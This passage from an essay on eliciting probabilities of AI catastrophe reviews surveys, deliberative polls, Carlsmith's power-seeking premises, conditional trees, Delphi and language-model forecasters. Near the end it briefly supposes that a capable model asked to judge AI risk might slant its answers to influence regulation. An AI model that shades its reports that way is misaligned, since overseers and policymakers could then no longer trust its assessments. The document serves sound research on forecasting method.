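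Psychologists have found in many experiments that people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. Most of those statements were about trivia, so the effect may be weaker for a claim as startling as a warning of human extinction. Researchers could test this by showing people one expert's warning once, the same warning in five articles, or warnings from five experts at different institutions. If the five articles raised people's estimates of the risk of extinction about as much as the five experts did, people would be treating repetition as evidence.

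Repeating an open-ended survey question would also be useful. If more Britons now name AI as a likely cause of extinction, the warnings have made AI easier to think of or less embarrassing to mention. Asking the same people for a probability would help to show whether they also think extinction from AI is more likely.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and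 After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after the event.

Attendees' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look larger than it was. Attendees chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The 50% and 70% figures are the midpoints of those ranges. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

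The answer ranges may have raised the estimates from the start. The middle option was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for someone with no idea. Five of the seven options began at 20% or more. AI researchers who answered a similar question gave a median estimate of 5%, which falls on the border between the two lowest options.

The 70% is also a conditional probability, not the audience's estimate of what will happen, because the survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who gives a 70% chance of catastrophe on that assumption, but sees a 50% chance that governments will step in and expects intervention to prevent the catastrophe, should put the overall risk at 35%.

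People who attend a talk on extinction from AI do not represent the public. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left early or skipped the second because they disliked the talk.

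Self-selection makes it harder to apply the result to other people, and without a control group it is also harder to know what caused the change. People may raise their answers after a talk because they have learned something, the scenario is fresh in their minds or they can tell what the speaker hopes for. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possibility of social pressure, which anonymous answers would reduce but not remove. The organisers could have randomly divided a larger group of volunteers between this talk and one on an unrelated subject, then asked everyone again a month later, when any increase caused only by the talk's vividness should have faded.

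Newcomers to the subject changed most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine moved up and none moved down, with an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points, and none of the ten self-described experts moved up. Two explanations fit this pattern. The talk may have contained arguments that were new to some people, who should then have changed their views more, but a dramatic story also has more effect on someone hearing it for the first time. The survey asked about familiarity only after the talk, so the talk may have changed how much people thought they had known beforehand.

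Kestin and Soares note that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they treat this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. It may be, but it is weak evidence that the new beliefs were better, because someone who can suddenly picture how a catastrophe would unfold is likely to feel both more worried and more certain.

### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi used random assignment to solve the problem of the missing control group. Across three studies, they assigned 10,800 participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits.

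Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in any case. This is evidence against the argument, often made by critics of the debate about extinction, that it draws attention away from problems such as discrimination and disinformation.

The September polls fit this result. Although 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. However, reading a few headlines in a survey is very different from weeks of heavy coverage. Even if people's capacity for worry is unlimited, politicians and newspapers have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects in politics and the news.

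These experiments show that headlines can raise concern, but they do not separate the effect of availability from the effect of learning. A headline about experts who fear extinction makes the danger easier to recall, but readers also learn from it that experts are worried. A review of a film about extinction would be a useful comparison because it brings extinction to mind without adding evidence.

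### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Ordinary polls record what people think before they have had much time to consider a subject. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer questions, receive briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts. They then answer the same questions again. A citizens' assembly also recruits people by lottery, but it usually has fewer members and ends with recommendations that the members write.

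Organisers have used both methods for AI. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum with Meta on how chatbots should advise and interact with people. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, and on the whole they came away more positive about AI. The same year, the British organisation Connected by Data took a panel of 11 members of the public to events held alongside the government's AI safety summit. In 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to advise on the European Union's approach to AI.

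None of the three assemblies seems to have asked participants how likely AI was to kill a million people, a tenth of humanity or everyone. They dealt mainly with how people should use and govern AI, so their results cannot show whether deliberation makes people more sensitive to the size of a catastrophe, or whether people take gradual loss of control more seriously after a careful explanation.

The Meta forum and the Harvard talk show how much the agenda can matter. People at the Meta forum discussed helpful chatbots and became more positive about AI, while those at the Harvard talk became more worried after discussing extinction. Each group may have responded sensibly to what it heard. A government that commissioned only one of these events would get a very different impression of informed public opinion depending on which one it chose.

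Good briefers can correct several of the errors that polls reveal. They can tell people that extinction is one of the outcomes under discussion, so that nobody overlooks it or feels silly for raising it. They can explain when five articles that people read in the same week all came from one post. They can also split "How concerned are you?" into two questions, first asking how likely a catastrophe is by a given date and then how much society should do to reduce that probability. Discussion can help too, because one member may think of a route to disaster, or a safeguard, that nobody else had considered.

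Giving each side equal time does not guarantee balance. An organiser might invite one speaker who puts the risk at 50% and another who puts it at 0.1%. Participants who settle halfway between them will say about 25%, whatever other experts think. The organiser could instead show how a large group of forecasters answered, but those estimates also have problems.

The examples in a briefing are even harder to balance. If a briefing describes an engineered virus in a page of vivid detail and gradual disempowerment in two abstract sentences, participants will probably find the virus more likely, even if the briefing says that experts disagree. Listing more dangers than safeguards would also tend to raise estimates, because of the unpacking effect.

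Organisers could measure this influence by writing several briefings with the same facts but different examples, then randomly assigning them to small groups. Some groups might read about a sudden attack, others about a slow loss of influence, and others about a danger that institutions noticed and stopped. If the groups' estimates differed by 20 points at the end, the choice of example would have shifted estimates more than the whole evening at Harvard did. Each group could also answer for a different death toll before seeing the other tolls, which would show whether discussion had made people more sensitive to scale.

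## Which elicitation procedures reduce these errors

Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes, so most of the evidence for the procedures below comes from other subjects, such as elections and coral bleaching.

### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step of a plan will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of many parts will fail. Decomposition replaces these direct judgments with smaller ones. If a catastrophe needs events A, B and C, a forecaster judges each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, then multiplies:

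P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

In 1975 Scott Armstrong and two colleagues gave 151 people estimation problems, either whole or broken into parts. People who worked through the parts did better, especially on problems they knew little about. Those problems had known answers, though, and nobody knows the right way to break down a question about AI catastrophe.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used six premises to decompose the fear that AI systems will take power from people. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, later put the same premises to them, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

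| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands the uses of power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
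| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The steps show where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest. Carlsmith regards the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, and leaving it out cuts the gap between the totals from a factor of about 25 to about 10. (In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.)

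When the superforecasters judged all six premises together, their median was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. The gap may come from multiplying medians rather than from any forecaster's mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. One answers 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the last 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%, but two of the three forecasters' own answers multiply to 9%. But the gap could also arise if long chains of premises push estimates down.

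### Chains that are too long and lists that are too generous

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this danger in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance of winning at 2%. Six stages at 50% each give 1.6%. Trump won, but one surprise cannot show that 2% was wrong, and the more cautious *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* on the Alignment Forum accepts that a low early estimate may have been reasonable. Silver's likelier mistake was to give Trump at most a 50% chance at each of the last two stages even if he had passed the first four. A candidate who gets that far is probably stronger than he first appeared.

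*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a 2016 discussion by Jeff Kaufman, includes one reason for such mistakes, which is that people find it hard to change their minds enough when the earlier success is only hypothetical.

Treating the stages of a cyberattack as independent can make the attack seem much less likely than it is. Suppose an attack has four stages, and there is a 50% chance that the attacker's AI is good at hacking. If it is, each stage has a 90% chance of success, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each stage then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the four chances gives 6%. But an attacker who has passed the first stage probably has a good AI, so the chances of passing the next three in turn are 82%, 89% and 90%, and the chance of passing all four is 33%.

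*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Estimating how each pair of quantities is related takes a lot of work, since five quantities form ten pairs and ten form 45.

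Reluctance to give extreme numbers also lowers the product. Six steps with a 99% chance each have a 94% chance of all happening, but a forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 53%. A catastrophe may also come by a route the chain leaves out, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

Adding up many routes can produce the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%. Someone who finds 1% too extreme and writes 5% for each will get about 40%. The unpacking effect would push the total even higher.

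Carlsmith tried to guard against such effects by rewriting the argument with three premises, which gave 4.6%, and by restating it in terms of things going well. Carlsmith admits that these checks are weak for someone already used to the six premises. The total is also sensitive to the probabilities assigned to the premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own high and low guesses for the premises gave totals of about 40% and 1%.

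Researchers could randomly assign people to judge the same outcome in one, three or six steps. If the totals fell as the number of steps rose, that would show that the number of steps affects the answer, but not which version is most accurate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives sensible advice on when to stop dividing a scenario into smaller steps. Small steps are easier to judge and to link to tests of AI systems, but experts may picture a different mechanism at each step, and their combined answers may then describe no scenario that could really happen. If data already show how often hackers get into a network, for example, splitting that stage further probably adds more error than it removes.

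### Conditional trees

A chain of steps shows what must happen before a catastrophe, but many of the steps may be decades away. A conditional tree uses nearer events that would change a forecaster's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that they thought were at least 10% likely and would change this probability a lot.

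The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will seriously restrict people's lives in some country, for example by keeping at least 5% of adults from taking part in a national election.

An event is informative if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast substantially. If C is the nearer event and U is extinction, a coherent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

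P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and an event C a 20% chance. If C would raise her extinction estimate to 3%, its absence must lower it to 0.5%. Her estimate will move by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 percentage points on average. A far more alarming event that would raise her estimate to 30%, but has only a 1% chance, would move it by about 0.6 points on average. The formula can also be used to check for consistency, because a forecaster contradicts herself if she says that C would raise her estimate but its absence would leave it unchanged.

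McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters rate questions from the trees and popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions with answers by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. The best question from the trees would resolve about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question.

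This is good evidence that the interviews produce useful questions, but the sample was small, and the eight people in it gave some of their answers in under a minute. The ratings also depend on what forecasters already believe. Someone who has never considered a slow loss of human influence will see little value in a question about its early signs. The 10% rule can exclude surprising events, including some that should change people's minds the most.

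Interviewees stated their probability of extinction before they started to think of ways it could happen, so the interview's scenarios could not affect that first number.

### Finding scenarios before judging them

Both methods depend on somebody having thought of the right scenarios. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model that covers only some routes underestimates the total risk. Such a model can still help compare safety measures, but it is a poor basis for declaring an AI system safe.

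People should list scenarios alone before they discuss them. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people brainstorming alone produced more ideas in total than the same number of people in a group, mainly because group members had to wait to speak. Listing scenarios alone also stops one person's vivid suggestion from influencing what the others list.

The overlap between two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes to catastrophe both have missed. Suppose one team lists 20 routes and another lists 15, with ten in common. Biologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same formula gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 routes. The teams have found 25 between them, so the estimate leaves five missing. The true number missing is likely higher, because teams that have read the same papers tend to find and miss the same routes.

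The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem, in which people assume that a plan has failed and explain why. A team studying AI might suppose that it is 2036 and AI has killed a million people, then write down how it happened. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan more than listing its weaknesses did. The experiment did not test whether the lower confidence was more accurate.

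A premortem could also create the bias it is meant to correct. Carroll's students thought an election result was more likely after they had imagined it, and a team that has imagined a million deaths may likewise judge that outcome more likely. It would help to balance the premortem with a second exercise, in which the team supposes that 2036 arrives without a catastrophe and explains what prevented one.

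Either exercise may miss dangers that have no familiar story. For these, Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic method by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the things it can act on and the parts of society it could affect. They consider how each could cause harm through skill or incompetence. They also trace each danger from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system. This makes it harder to skip an unexciting possibility, but assessors can still overlook anything the list leaves out.

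Any such search soon produces more scenarios than experts can judge. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives a cybersecurity example in which combining attackers, targets and methods yields 560 possibilities. It keeps those supported by history and plausibility, plus a few with novel features. This selection is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime, but for an unprecedented catastrophe it would reintroduce availability bias by discarding whatever has never happened.

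Different people should find the scenarios and assign the probabilities. Forecasters could first record a total probability, then read a list of routes to catastrophe compiled by another team and mark the ones that are new to them. Only the new routes give a forecaster a clear reason to revise the total. If forecasters who already knew every route also raised their estimates, the list was probably affecting them through vividness or unpacking.

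### Delphi and IDEA

Group procedures let people correct misunderstandings and learn from one another without just following whoever speaks most forcefully. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of separate individuals in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Delphi is slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds usually take three to four months and that some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

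The IDEA protocol adds open discussion to the Delphi method. Its name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question and answers alone.
2. The group discusses the answers.
3. Each expert gives a final, separate answer.
4. The organisers combine the final answers.

In the IDEA procedure, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value for each quantity, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies within the range. Asking for more than a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals.

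Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol in 2018 with 76 people who forecast 14 events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers. Discussion improved both kinds of answer, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording, so it should also help with phrases such as "permanent disempowerment".

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that forecasters in teams also beat those working alone four years in a row in the Good Judgment Project. The project won forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. But on AI catastrophe, months of discussion between specialists and superforecasters hardly changed either side's estimates, and nobody can tell whether the discussion made them more accurate.

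Agreement cannot remove a bias that all members share. Suppose every expert's answer contains a shared error of size b and a personal error with standard deviation s. The average of n experts then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

If the experts' shared error b is 3 percentage points and their individual error s is 5, a single expert's typical error is √(9 + 25), or 5.8 points. Averaging 25 experts reduces it to √(9 + 1), or 3.2, but no number of experts can get it below 3. If they have all pictured the same robot uprising, discussing it may bring their answers closer together and make the group look more certain while leaving the shared error unchanged.

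Organisers can reduce this problem by recruiting people who learned about AI in different ways, such as security engineers, historians of technology and economists. This works only if their errors differ, and people from ten professions may make similar errors if they all learned about AI risk from the same book.

The way organisers combine answers can also introduce an error. The Good Judgment Project averaged forecasts as log odds and then usually moved the result closer to 0% or 100%, because a group often knows more than its average forecast reflects. Mellers and colleagues found this method up to 60% more accurate than a simple average. But the project could use known outcomes to decide how far to move the result. If organisers raised the odds behind a 2% chance of extinction to the power of 1.5, the chance would fall to 0.3%, and they would have no past extinctions to check whether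 that was an improvement.

### Giving more weight to better judges

Performance weighting gives more influence to people who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, experts answer the questions of real interest and also some whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which the true figure should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The truth should therefore lie between a well-calibrated expert's lowest and highest values on about 90% of questions.

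The organisers multiply each expert's calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. Very poorly calibrated experts get no weight, however narrow their ranges are.

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them. To avoid this, Abigail Colson and Cooke used cross-validation in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, setting the weights with 80% of the test questions and judging them on the other 20%. On a combined score for calibration and information, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. However, equal weights were better calibrated, and performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. That trade-off is doubtful for rare catastrophes, since a range that is too narrow may leave out the outcome people are worried about.

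Suitable test questions are also hard to find. Organisers could ask about next year's AI incidents or the results of unpublished safety tests, but skill at predicting these may not carry over to predicting extinction. The choice of questions could also determine whose forecasts get more weight. In the 2022 tournament, questions about AI progress alone would have favoured the AI specialists, while the full set of 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored would have justified roughly equal weights.

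Even perfect weights have a limited effect, because the combined forecast must lie between the lowest and highest individual ones. In that tournament, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Combining these medians with 80% of the weight on the specialists produces 2.5%, and with 80% on the superforecasters, 0.9%.

### Base rates and training

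The Good Judgment Project also trained some of its forecasters. According to Mellers and colleagues, the course taught them to start from how often similar events had happened (the base rate) and to consider several groups of similar events. It recommended averaging estimates from different sources, using decision trees and watching for overconfidence. The training took less than an hour, and a 2016 analysis by Welton Chang and colleagues found that it made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate by the Brier score.

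This is a good return on an hour, but the questions were about politics and economics, where similar cases are easy to find. For AI, the choice of comparison can determine the answer. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has not happened in n previous cases:

P = 1 / (n + 2)

A forecaster who compares advanced AI with ten world-changing technologies, none of which caused extinction, gets an 8% chance of extinction. With 100 major inventions she gets 1%, and with 1,000 ordinary ones 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of these figures is 3%, and the geometric mean is 0.9%. None of those inventions could make plans of its own, and the comparisons leave out this difference, which may matter most.

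Base rates are more useful for individual steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with how often cyberattacks succeed without AI, then asks experts how much AI would change that rate. To test whether a cybersecurity expert was checking the estimates, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with plenty of data. The base-rate approach works less well for a loss of control over AI, because there is no earlier rate to start from.

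### Language models as judges

A panel of language models can answer hundreds of questions in the time it takes to schedule a human panel. Lorenz and Fritz tested panels in which one model answered as five experts with different professional roles. They asked each panel to estimate how often an AI agent had succeeded at hacking tasks, using descriptions and other agents' results but not that agent's own. The two leading commercial models they used had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and their estimates correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98.

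The panels were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true figure only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. On one set, the largest deviation occurred when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. Forecasting AI catastrophe requires extrapolating much further beyond known cases. The accuracy tests also used only one round of answers, so they do not show whether Delphi-style feedback improves the models' estimates.

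Models are useful for testing questions. Lorenz and Fritz found a consistent gap between simulated and human experts' estimates about ransomware, and traced it to ambiguous instructions. When they repeated the exercise with clearer instructions, they got consistent estimates. Researchers could similarly use models to test a question about extinction with different formats, categories and orders before taking up experts' time. Models may not react to wording as people do, so these tests could find some problems but not rule out others.

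Agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than agreement with facts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human estimates on average. The simulated experts' answers varied less than the humans' did, perhaps because one model playing five roles does not produce five independent judgments. The simulated estimates of total risk also sometimes fell when the AI in the scenario became more capable, while the human estimates rose steadily. This is a failure to respond properly to scale, one of the errors a good procedure should remove.

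Telling a model to follow good human forecasting practice does not reliably help either. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024. Asking for base rates seemed to help slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance. Decomposition and premortem prompts made no clear difference, and asking for "Bayesian reasoning" made forecasts worse. Newer models may respond differently.

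AI forecasters have since become much better. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the comparison uses superforecasters' answers from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Both could be right, since matching individuals' forecasts from 2024 is easier than beating a team that can revise its forecasts.

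Unprecedented events are a harder test for AI forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two of them put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down at 1% and 2.2%. These estimates are similar, but that is weak evidence of their accuracy if both systems learned from much the same text. A model trained on thousands of stories about robot uprisings and few about gradual disempowerment might also reproduce people's judgments about which danger is more likely.

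Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, because the systems judging the danger are of the same kind as the systems that may cause it. A capable model might slant its answers if it recognised that they would affect how people regulate AI. The workshop's participants wanted more research on simulated experts because human experts are scarce, but nobody has checked the models' estimates of catastrophic risk against real outcomes. Jackson and colleagues recommend using the models within a structured process and under human oversight.

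### Which remedy suits which error

The table separates remedies that researchers have tested on judgments about AI catastrophe from those they have tested only on judgments about other topics. None of the tests on AI catastrophe could measure accuracy.

| Error | Remedy | Tested on AI catastrophe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating a detailed story | Multiply the probabilities of its steps | Yes | Superforecasters' medians implied 0.2%, against 1% when they judged the whole |
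| Watching popular events instead of informative ones | Conditional trees | Yes | Questions for 2030 were nine times as informative |
| Using ordinary percentages for tiny chances | Ask for odds and show examples | Yes, on the public | The median for extinction by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million |
| Hearing only one side's scenarios | Long debates between opponents | Yes | Estimates barely moved |
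| Ignoring the size of a disaster | Get one answer first, then show several sizes | Only elsewhere | Side-by-side comparison made students more sensitive to lives saved |
| Spreading probability evenly over categories | Vary the categories and correct for the pull | Only elsewhere | Preliminary evidence of better estimates |
| Missing routes that are hard to picture | Separate lists, premortems, systematic search | Only elsewhere | Separate lists gave more ideas and premortems lowered confidence |
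| Personal errors and misread questions | Delphi or IDEA | Only elsewhere | Groups were usually more accurate |
| Trusting poor judges as much as good ones | Performance weighting | Only elsewhere | Better combined scores in 26 of 33 studies, but worse calibration |
| Neglecting how often similar events happen | Training in base rates | Only elsewhere | Forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate |
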